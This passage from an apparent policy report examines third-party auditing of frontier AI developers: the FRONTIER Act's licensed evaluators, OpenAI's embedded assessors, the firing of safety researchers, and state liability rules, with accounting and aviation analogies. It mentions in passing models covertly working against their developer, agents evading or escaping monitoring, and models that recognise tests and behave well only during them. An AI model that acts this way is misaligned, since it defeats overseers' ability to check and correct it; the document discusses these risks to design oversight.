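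If the IVO determines between regular reports that an earlier finding of acceptable risk is no longer valid, it has seven days to send a supplemental report to the department and the developer. The developer then has seven days to reply, and the IVO has seven more to give an opinion on the reply. But the duty to publish covers only the regular reports, so an old report could stay on the developer's website for months after the IVO had privately withdrawn the report's main conclusion. Congress could fix this by requiring the developer to post a notice next to the old report.

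An IVO that determines there is an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours of that determination. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An IVO that saw signs of an escape could spend a week confirming them before the 72 hours began. Some delay is sensible, because a false alarm could shut down a product that many people use, but regulations could require the IVO to tell officials about a serious suspicion while it is still checking.

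The yearly compliance auditor would have weaker rights. The developer could forbid this auditor from taking notes or copying documents, and the bill does not require those limits to be narrow. An auditor without notes would struggle to defend its opinion a year later, and anyone re-checking the work would have little to examine. IVOs, by contrast, must keep their supporting materials for at least five years.

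### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* works inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work on site. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators see whatever the developer's own staff would see when doing similar safety work, and that the developer explain any refusal. They also want the assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

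The chief executives' promises in September 2026 came close to this. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The arrangements announced since are narrower in some respects and hard to compare.

Anthropic's partner is Accenture, whose evaluators are to have employee-like access. NPR reports that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. According to CNBC, Anthropic was also discussing pilots of "elements" of embedded evaluation with METR and other non-profits in October.

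OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the company for giving each assessor different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would catch it | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI approves |
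| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run in the first phase; a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by analysing models' internals | Access described only as "deep"; findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

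METR has the valuable freedom to set its own priorities and design its own experiments within its one training run. OpenAI has also tentatively agreed with METR to repeat an earlier test of its monitoring. Goodfire's job looks more like consulting than auditing, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed of the four. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for security, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but not because it is unfavourable. The same principle applies to redactions. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may then explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions.

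Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is reasonable for claims about events that leave a record. If an employee says someone switched off a monitor on 3 May, Apollo can look for the logs. The rule works badly for a claim that managers pressed a team to finish its tests early, because they may never have put that in writing. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal but not what the employee said.

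Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff. The agreements are a useful start, but they resemble four commissioned studies more than the access Altman promised.

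An auditor who spends four months beside a safety team learns which documents are out of date and whom to ask about a strange result, but may also come to share the team's view of its work. The audit firm could reduce this risk by having the embedded staff collect the evidence, while colleagues who have never worked in the building decide what it shows and sign the report.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

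An evaluator also depends on employees who feel safe talking to it. News emerged in early October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni say the company objected to how they dealt with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

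Balesni gave a similar account, which appears in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He wrote that during his exit call, OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI rejects their explanation. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the alleged misconduct involved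 sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. But Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but METR was still among the four assessors in November. The dismissals may have a more lasting effect on the remaining staff. CNBC quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to outside groups. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot easily judge what they may tell an evaluator.

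Apollo's terms could add to this caution. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Someone worried about a manager's decision may therefore say nothing. The FRONTIER Act's access clause covers staff but does not guarantee them a private interview. A better clause would let any employee speak in confidence about matters within the scope of the assessment, and specify which secrets remain off limits.

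### What the researchers' letter asks for

In September, before OpenAI signed its agreements, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators published a letter on the terms evaluators should get. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they urged developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who meaningfully disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that each developer admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as the developer's own safety staff.

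OpenAI's November programme includes several groups, and its protocols have a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Apollo also has some protection against censorship. But the programme falls well short of equal access, because the assessors have different rights from each other and from OpenAI's employees.

Equal access would help readers interpret disagreements. If Apollo and METR examined the same training run and only one found signs of deception, other experts could compare their methods. When each group sees different evidence, readers cannot tell whether one assessor is better or saw more. But the four assessors have different tasks, and a group that studies training does not need every customer record. A sensible rule would give each assessor an equal right to request the evidence its task requires.

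### Secrecy and publication

Developers have good reasons for keeping some of this material secret. A report that explains how an agent can avoid monitoring may help an attacker before the company fixes the fault. Evaluators may also learn how a company trains its models, sometimes by overhearing a conversation, and later take that knowledge to a rival. A court may also force a company to disclose a report, as when a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues warn that if assessments stay voluntary, only the companies that agree to them will bear such risks.

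But these reasons justify controls on evaluators more than excluding them. Companies can lend evaluators locked-down computers, log what they open and supervise their visits. Developers already trust employees with many of their secrets, and some of those employees will leave for competitors. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator under a strict cooling-off period could pose less of this risk than an employee who can move directly to a competitor.

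OpenAI used several such controls when METR and Redwood tested its monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and that the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the flaws, while the public got only a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI later told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

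Withholding the technical details was reasonable while the flaws were unfixed. Hiding the redactions themselves is harder to justify, because readers then cannot tell whether a cut removed a password or a serious finding. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive information and leave the evaluator in control of the rest. The evaluator would also state whether any cut affected the report's conclusions.

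Another possible safeguard for developers is an exit clause that would let a company withdraw before publication. This would be a bad rule for audits that the public is meant to rely on. If ten developers were assessed and the three with the worst results withdrew quietly, the public would see only seven good reports. At the very least, the auditor should be free to announce that a developer withdrew.

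The FRONTIER Act is better than OpenAI's summer arrangement on most of these points. The government receives the IVO's full report, and the developer must describe and justify each type of redaction in the public copy. But outsiders cannot get the full report through freedom-of-information requests, so almost everything they learn depends on the public copy. One permitted ground for redaction is protecting the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which are much of what the IVO is meant to assess. In the invented case, the developer might cite this ground to remove the whole finding about the internal tool.

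Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction they consider too broad. The bill does not give the IVO this right, although the IVO knows best what is missing. Congress could let the IVO request a review too. It could also require the developer to publish technical details once the developer has fixed a flaw and the IVO has confirmed the fix, perhaps after 90 days. The IVO's overall conclusion and any refusal of access should stay public throughout, since neither would normally help an attacker or a competitor.

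## Deciding the legal effect of an audit

An auditor's report can be used in a lawsuit years after it was written. If an AI system injures somebody, the developer will want the court to treat a favourable audit as proof that it was careful, and the injured person may want to sue the auditor for missing the fault. A legislature can write special rules for both matters or leave them to the ordinary law of negligence, under which people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

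The weakest protection for developers treats the audit as one piece of evidence, which the judge or jury weighs with everything else. A *rebuttable presumption* is stronger, because the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care until the other side produces enough evidence that it did not. An *affirmative defence* is stronger still, because a developer that proves it held a certificate wins the case even if it was careless.

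### California's retreat from a legal shield

SB 813 originally proposed an affirmative defence to lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have let the defendant win if a state-designated private body had certified the AI system at the time of the injury, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct. The defence covered companies that used the system as well as its developer. Committee staff gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but still puts its cars on the road, where one kills a pedestrian. The family could not hold either the company or the developer liable.

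The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards. A coalition of three civil-society groups asked Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, to remove the defence, objecting that a developer could keep it even while the state was withdrawing the certifier's designation. In response to these concerns and those of the committee's staff, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption, which protected only developers.

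That presumption was weak. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. In a negligence case the plaintiff has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, and that evidence would usually have defeated the presumption. The presumption would have mattered mainly to plaintiffs who had little direct evidence and wanted the jury to infer carelessness from the accident itself.

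Amendments in January 2026 removed the presumption, as the digests published by CalMatters show. The California Senate Rules Committee analysis from that month does not identify who asked for the change. The current rule came from amendments that McNerney accepted in July. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) attributes them only to "further stakeholder feedback".

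The enacted text, reproduced by GovBuddy, applies to lawsuits over harm from developing, modifying or using AI. In these lawsuits, "the fact that an audit has been performed" to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

This wording refers to whether an audit was performed, not to its result. A developer could tell the jury that it hired an auditor, and the plaintiff could reply that the developer ignored a serious flaw the auditor found. A developer that doubts its own safeguards might therefore prefer not to commission an audit. The rule also depends on standards that the state agency has yet to identify. Courts could already consider a relevant audit, so the clause will probably change few outcomes.

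### Ohio's stronger presumption

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, would give much more protection. The state's attorney general would license IVOs, and developers could choose whether to have an IVO verify their systems. If an IVO had verified the system, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable at all. The presumption would apply only if the injury arose from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and did verify, so verification for cyberattack risks would not help in a lawsuit over a chatbot's medical advice.

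To overcome the presumption, the plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the "more likely than not" of most civil cases. That evidence would have to show that the defendant did at least one of the following, and that this was a proximate cause of the injury:

- engaged in intentional, wilful or reckless misconduct;
- obtained the verification through material misstatements or omissions;
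- broke a promise to the IVO or a condition of the verification;
- failed to tell the IVO about new risks, known weaknesses or important changes;
- failed to make a correction that the IVO had prescribed.

Much of this list is sensible, because a developer that hides a flaw from its auditor loses the protection. But the list omits ordinary carelessness, so a developer that should have noticed a flaw and didn't would have nothing to disclose and could keep the protection.

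The bill is harsher on auditors than on developers. The attorney general would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a system it had verified caused material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, but could first give the IVO a chance to fix the problem. An IVO could therefore lose its business over an accident for which the developer paid nothing.

### One injury claim under different rules

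Suppose the filter that had to block 95 percent of hacking requests has passed its compliance audit. A criminal rewords a request until it gets through on the eighteenth attempt. The model then breaks into a clinic's network and shuts down a pump, causing a patient $2 million in damages. The patient sues the developer, arguing that a careful company would have closed the account after a few blocked requests. The patient's best evidence is an email from one of the developer's engineers warning about repeated attempts. Assume for comparison that the same audit would count under every rule.

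If the audit has no legal effect, the jury doesn't hear about it and decides whether a careful company would have acted on the email. If the audit is evidence of care, the developer shows the jury the auditor's signed opinion. The patient's lawyer replies that the auditor checked whether the developer followed the 95 percent rule, not whether the rule was good enough. The opinion may still impress some jurors. The email would probably be enough to overcome California's 2025 presumption, and the jury would then decide much as before.

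Ohio's presumption would be far harder to beat. The patient could try to prove that the developer hid the warning from the auditor, but would also have to prove that hiding it caused the injury, by showing that the auditor would have insisted on closing accounts and that closing them would have stopped the attack. If the developer had shown the auditor the email and the auditor approved the filter anyway, the patient would probably need to prove recklessness. If no engineer had ever noticed the problem, the patient would probably lose.

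| Effect of the audit | What the patient must prove | Chance of winning | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Carelessness, as more likely than not | 60% | $1.2 million |
| Evidence of care | The same, but the jury hears about the audit | 50% | $1 million |
| California's 2025 presumption | The same, after producing some contrary evidence | 50% | $1 million |
| Ohio's presumption | Listed misconduct that caused the injury, by clear and convincing evidence | 15% | $300,000 |
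| California's original defence | Intentional misconduct | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The probabilities are invented, but they show how much the developer's expected cost depends on the evidence needed to overcome a presumption. California's presumption hardly changes that cost, while Ohio's, despite its similar name, cuts it by three quarters.

### Whether an audit should protect the developer

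The main argument for protection is that a voluntary scheme has to offer developers something. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill for encouraging cooperation within a predictable framework. Predictability is valuable to developers because they would rather learn what counts as careful from an auditor than wait for a jury to decide.

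There is a little evidence that the incentive matters. In January 2026, after the presumption was gone, the trade group TechNet complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Senate Rules Committee. But TechNet had also opposed the bill when it contained the much stronger affirmative defence, so legal protection alone was not enough to win its support.

The argument against protection is that developers pay less for the flaws they miss, and injured people absorb the loss. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certified developers would have little economic reason to do more than certification required. Protection also makes a certificate from a lenient auditor more valuable. In the example, Ohio's presumption saves the developer $900,000 on one claim compared with an audit that has no legal effect. A developer that expected ten such claims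 could expect to save $9 million by finding an auditor willing to verify its system. If developers choose their auditors, these savings add to the pressure on auditors to be lenient.

Both sides had interests of their own. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, hoped to become one of the certifiers, and a strong shield would have made its certificates easier to sell. The Consumer Attorneys' members earn their living from lawsuits that the shield would have blocked. The Consumer Attorneys still have the better argument, because courts can already give a good audit the weight it deserves, and the shield would have required them to give a bad audit the same weight.

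The argument about incentives also stops applying once audits are compulsory, because developers no longer need to be persuaded to have them. A voluntary scheme has other inducements. The Judiciary Committee suggested that certification could pay for itself by earning the trust of customers and government buyers. A state could strengthen this incentive by buying AI only from developers that have had an adequacy assessment, which would reward them without taking anything from people they injure.

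If a legislature still wants a presumption, it should copy Ohio's limits on which risks are covered and its penalties for hiding information. It should also require an adequacy assessment, because following a bad rule is poor evidence of care. But it should let a plaintiff win with ordinary proof of carelessness. The presumption would then give developers little protection, which is probably for the best.

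### Immunity for federally licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would protect the auditor but not the developer, which is nearly the opposite of the first version of SB 813. No provision shields a developer from lawsuits just because an IVO approved its model, and states could still enforce generally applicable laws, which should include negligence law. California's evidence rule would probably remain in force too, because it imposes no new duty on developers.

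A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for loss when a catastrophic risk from a model it had assessed materialised, even if the IVO had been grossly careless. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, roughly as in California law, so the injured patient in the clinic could still try to sue an IVO under ordinary law. That would be difficult, because American courts often limit an auditor's liability for carelessness to its client and a few others.

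The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. It requires a plaintiff to show, among other things, that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence and would have to sue in federal court. Evidence of intent would most likely be in the IVO's internal documents, but the plaintiff could not demand them until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the judge had ruled on any such request. An IVO that had followed the law and the Commerce Department's rules would win automatically.

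The exception covers only bodily harm, so it would not help property owners. If an IVO knowingly hid a flaw, and an AI system then destroyed $5 billion of equipment without hurting anyone, the owners could sue the developer but not the IVO.

The bill gives no reason for the immunity, but the size of the possible claims suggests one. Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from one developer, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion catastrophe for which a court would blame the IVO. The expected claims are $10 million a year, twice the fee, and an insurer would have to charge more than that to cover them in full. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected claims would fall to $1 million a year, but a single claim would still equal 2,000 years of fees. Few organisations would accept that risk, and losing many of them would harm the field.

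However, full immunity goes further than this problem requires. A non-profit with $10 million in assets cannot pay more than that, so a $10 billion claim threatens it no more than a $10 million one, unless it is insured. Victims would collect little from it with or without the immunity. The immunity is worth most to large consulting and accounting firms, which could pay much more and so need it least. A better rule would cap an IVO's liability for carelessness at perhaps ten times its yearly fee, or $50 million in this example, an amount an insurer could more plausibly cover. Liability for deliberate deception should have no cap, and the exception should include property damage.

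The immunity provision also does not mention the yearly compliance auditor, who could be sued over the same catastrophe. A subcontractor would "stand in the place of" the IVO that hired it, but the clause lists only obligations, so it is unclear whether the biologists who did the testing would share the immunity.

The bill would forbid IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting material facts in their reports, but it sets no fine for doing so. If an IVO's careless report preceded a catastrophe, the main formal penalty left would be losing its licence.

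## Supervising auditors and withdrawing recognition

The threat of losing a licence restrains a careless auditor only if a supervisor can detect the carelessness and is willing to act on it. Detecting it is hard because a lenient report on a dangerous model can look much like an honest report on a safe one. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because auditors would face a "stark binary incentive" to do rigorous work or lose their licences. He also expects reputation to help, since no developer wants an IVO known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers notice speed and price much more readily than rigour, which they mostly experience as bad news, so somebody else has to check for rigour.

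### How to recognise a lenient auditor

The most direct way to check auditors is to repeat some of their audits, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Suppose a developer's system has 20 flaws and the first auditor reported 12. A second team that catches 90 percent of the flaws would report 18, and about 7 of those would be missing from the first report. If the first auditor had reported 18, the second team would add only about 2. The supervisor would have to exclude flaws that appeared after the first audit, since developers change their systems all the time.

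Repeats don't have to be very frequent. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO with two clients would file at least four reports a year. If the supervisor picked one report in five at random, it would have a 59 percent chance of repeating at least one of that IVO's reports within a year, and an 83 percent chance within two.

An inspector has to read the first auditor's working papers to find out whether the auditor missed a flaw or found it and left it out, because a repeat audit cannot show this. The papers include test logs, drafts, time sheets and messages to the developer. An inspector might see that the auditor rated a flaw as serious in a draft, then had a call with the developer, and rated the same flaw as minor in the final report. There may be a good reason for the change, but the auditor should be able to give it.

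The federal bill text published by the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Commerce Department and the Attorney General see an IVO's unredacted report and "supporting materials" on request. The department's regulations should define that phrase to include drafts and abandoned findings, because a note that contradicts a report might not count as supporting it. California's AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq, while the federal bill requires five.

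Employees may be the easiest source of information about an auditor's misconduct. A junior evaluator who saw a finding dropped from a report can tell an inspector which draft to ask for. AB 1405 forbids registered auditors from retaliating against employees for specified kinds of whistleblowing, according to the digest published by CalMatters.

A supervisor can also give two auditors the same model and access. Suppose one gets the model to break into a practice network in 2 of 50 attempts and the other in 14 of 50. Luck would rarely produce such a large gap, but the second auditor may have given the model better tools. The supervisor could ask the first auditor to repeat the test with those tools. If the count rises to about 14, the first auditor's method was weak, and if it stays near 2, an inspector should watch how the staff run the test. Agreement between auditors is less informative,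 especially if both hired the same subcontractor.

Finally, the supervisor can use incidents that follow a favourable report to decide which audits to inspect. If an agent escapes from a system that an auditor approved, an inspector can ask whether the weakness was within the audit's scope, whether the auditor had the access needed to find it, and whether anyone recorded it. The supervisor should treat incidents that the auditor uncovered differently from those that an outsider discovered after the auditor had found nothing, so that auditors are not penalised for searching hard.

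The recommendations in California's November report would make this evidence available sooner. They include giving developers 48 hours to report critical incidents instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The state's emergency office would also investigate after each emergency shutdown order, according to UA.News. It could read the auditor's papers during the investigation.

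### What inspectors found at accounting firms

American accounting firms used to review each other. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen's quality controls in 2001 and gave them a clean report, which came out a few weeks after Andersen's client Enron went bankrupt. Andersen employees had shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that summer. (The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when there was little left of the firm to save.)

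Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random, then read the working papers and question the staff.

Inspectors of financial audits found that in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39 percent in 2024, the firm had signed its opinion without enough evidence to support at least part of it. The rates for the four largest American firms were lower, at 26 and 20 percent. These figures don't mean that the companies' accounts were wrong, and they probably overstate the average because inspectors seek out risky audits. Even so, auditors still make this mistake often, despite working in a mature profession with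 detailed standards and yearly inspections.

Some evidence suggests that inspection makes auditors stricter. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors in countries that barred its inspections. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. The countries differ in other ways too, so inspection may not explain the whole gap.

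Auditors can also game inspections. Current and former PCAOB employees helped staff at KPMG, another of the large firms, obtain confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. The KPMG staff then reviewed and revised the papers for some of those audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

The lesson for AI is that a body that does not compete with the auditors should routinely read their working papers and keep its choice of audits secret. An IVO asked to review another IVO would be in Deloitte's position, judging a rival that may judge it next year. The comparison with financial auditing is limited because AI lacks settled standards. PCAOB inspectors can check hundreds of audits a year against detailed rules on evidence, while inspectors of IVOs might see a dozen reports a year and have no agreed standard for whether a safeguard is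 adequate. It would be much easier for them to prove that an auditor skipped a test than that its judgement was poor.

### The FRONTIER Act's grounds for revocation

The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to revoke an IVO's licence after any of six findings, and the regulations could add more.

| Finding that requires revocation | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | The plan lists a biologist who never agreed to take part |
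| The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work | It promised 500 attempts in each hacking test and made 50 |
| A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry | A developer's largest investor buys the IVO |
| Models it verified are or were inadequately safeguarded, unless the IVO proves a defence | A second team shows that a filter the IVO approved barely works |
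| New technology has made its methods obsolete | New models recognise its tests and behave well only during them |
| It has failed to comply with its duties under the bill's section on verification | It files a report two weeks late |

Read literally, the last ground would end an organisation's business over a late report. Officials would presumably avoid making the formal finding in such a case, but then auditors could no longer rely on the rule to know what to expect. The department can soften this, because the bill also requires it to specify which circumstances call for corrective action and which for the loss of a licence.

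California's voluntary designation under SB 813 leaves more to judgement. In the text reproduced by CalMatters, the agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. These procedures must take into account departures from standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The list does not include how the audited models turn out. Suspension is also useful because it lets the agency act before it is certain.

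AB 1405 relies on complaints and investigations to supervise the auditors on its register. A violation is grounds for removing an auditor from the register and referring the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement body. According to Mondaq, the California Board of Accountancy coordinates enforcement for licensed accountants. An accounting firm and an evaluation group that did an audit together could therefore answer to different supervisors for the same mistake.

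### Losing a licence because a model was unsafe

The fourth federal ground is the most ambitious because it makes an auditor's licence depend partly on results. Fathom (2026), which wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, praised the bill for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field."

This ground for withdrawing recognition can be met without a disaster. The bill counts a model as adequately safeguarded if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a repeat audit could show that a model failed this test before anyone was hurt. A disaster would not by itself prove a failure, since a model with a small and acceptable risk could still cause one.

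An IVO can keep its licence by proving two things. It must have identified the relevant weakness in a report and recommended adequate corrective action. The failure must also be due to the developer's not taking that action, and not to any deficiency in the IVO's own work. The earlier example, in which a developer's monitors miss every agent launched from one internal tool, shows how the defence would work:

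- If the IVO reported the gap and the developer ignored it, the IVO keeps its licence.
- If the developer promised a fix, the IVO signed an opinion that the fix was adequate, and the fix did not work, the defence probably fails, because the IVO misjudged the fix.
- If the developer hid the tool and the IVO never learned of it, the defence fails, because the IVO had identified nothing.

The defence weakens one motive for leniency, since an auditor that plays down a serious flaw loses its protection. But it also gives auditors a reason to warn about every possible flaw. A report with 150 recommendations would protect the auditor if most flaws surfaced later, but the developer wouldn't know which ten mattered. The department could reduce this problem by requiring IVOs to rank their findings and accepting the defence only for flaws they had ranked as serious.

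The defence also protects the auditor's licence even if the flaw remains. The developer must describe what it has done or will do about each of the IVO's recommendations, but the bill's section on verification does not expressly require it to follow them. Fathom's main request for an amendment addresses this omission by asking that the government have more ways to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

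### The certifier of the PIP breast implants

The bill makes no exception for an auditor that was deceived, which has happened in the European Union. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the company's quality system and checked it for more than a decade.

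According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, but never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted telling employees to hide the evidence of the fraud from the inspectors. The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

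The court held that under the rules then in force, a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. It had to do whatever was necessary only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it too was a victim of PIP's fraud. French courts disagreed for years about whether it was liable, and in 2021 the Paris court of appeal found it negligent. TÜV Rheinland remained a notified body throughout.

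A supervisor who checked only whether TÜV Rheinland had followed the required procedure might have found little wrong. Supervisors should therefore also check whether auditors look for concealment by making surprise visits and comparing a company's account with records it kept for other purposes. European rules now require notified bodies to visit medical device makers unannounced at least once every five years. An AI auditor could compare a developer's declared training runs with its electricity bills and chip usage, and a supervisor could ask to see that comparison.

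However, surprise visits would expose hidden models and switched-off filters better than hidden behaviour. A laboratory can determine what an implant contains by testing it, but an auditor who arrives unannounced and copies a model may still fail to bring out its dangerous abilities.

Revoking the licence of every deceived auditor would also be too harsh. A fairer rule would let an auditor keep its licence if it can show that it did the checks a sceptical auditor would have done and that the developer deliberately defeated them. TÜV Rheinland would have struggled to meet that standard.

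### Why disasters are a poor guide to auditors

Catastrophes are too rare to be the main evidence for revoking licences. The earlier figures for private regulators put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 for each client of a bad regulator and 1 in 1,000 for each client of a good one. If the same figures applied to auditors and one auditor in ten were bad, a bad auditor with two clients would have a better than even chance of going 34 years without a catastrophe. If a catastrophe did happen, the chance that the auditor involved was bad would be only about 53 percent, because good auditors are so much more common. Revoking licences automatically after a catastrophe would therefore remove a good auditor almost half the time, and would usually leave a bad one licensed for decades.

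It would also be a weak deterrent. That bad auditor has about a 2 percent chance each year of losing its licence over a catastrophe. If the licence is worth $5 million to the auditor, its expected loss is about $100,000 a year. It would probably save more than that by cutting a month of testing by a team of six.

Repeat audits and inspections avoid this problem because they can identify a bad auditor in its first year. An incident is still a good reason to inspect. The supervisor should then judge the auditor on what it did with the information it had, because even a good auditor's clients can have incidents through bad luck, and a bad auditor can go decades without one.

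### Boeing and the supervisor's own expertise

All these methods need supervisors who understand the work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft makers do much of the certification on its behalf. At Boeing, an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw about 1,500 such employees.

Boeing 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. In 2020, the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development and that key FAA staff did not know enough about the change. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure.

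The FAA was slow to act even after the first crash. Its analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed three months after the analysis.

The Boeing case shows that a supervisor needs enough experts of its own to follow important changes after the first approval. If a developer gives its model a powerful new tool in June, it has changed what the auditor approved in March, and someone in government should be able to tell whether the change matters. The comparison is limited because the people certifying Boeing's aircraft were on Boeing's payroll, which makes them more like a developer's own safety team than an outside auditor. An IVO is a separate organisation, so its staff should find it easier to resist a developer's managers.

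It is unclear where the Commerce Department would find such experts. The *Great American AI Act*, the draft that the FRONTIER Act grew from, gave CAISI a role in overseeing IVOs and authorised $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029, according to King. The FRONTIER Act leaves that out. King still wants Congress to invest in CAISI as a source of shared testing methods, with other officials in charge of licensing. If those officials had no testers of their own, they could check that an IVO's paperwork was complete but would have to take its results on trust.

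### What the yearly reports would reveal

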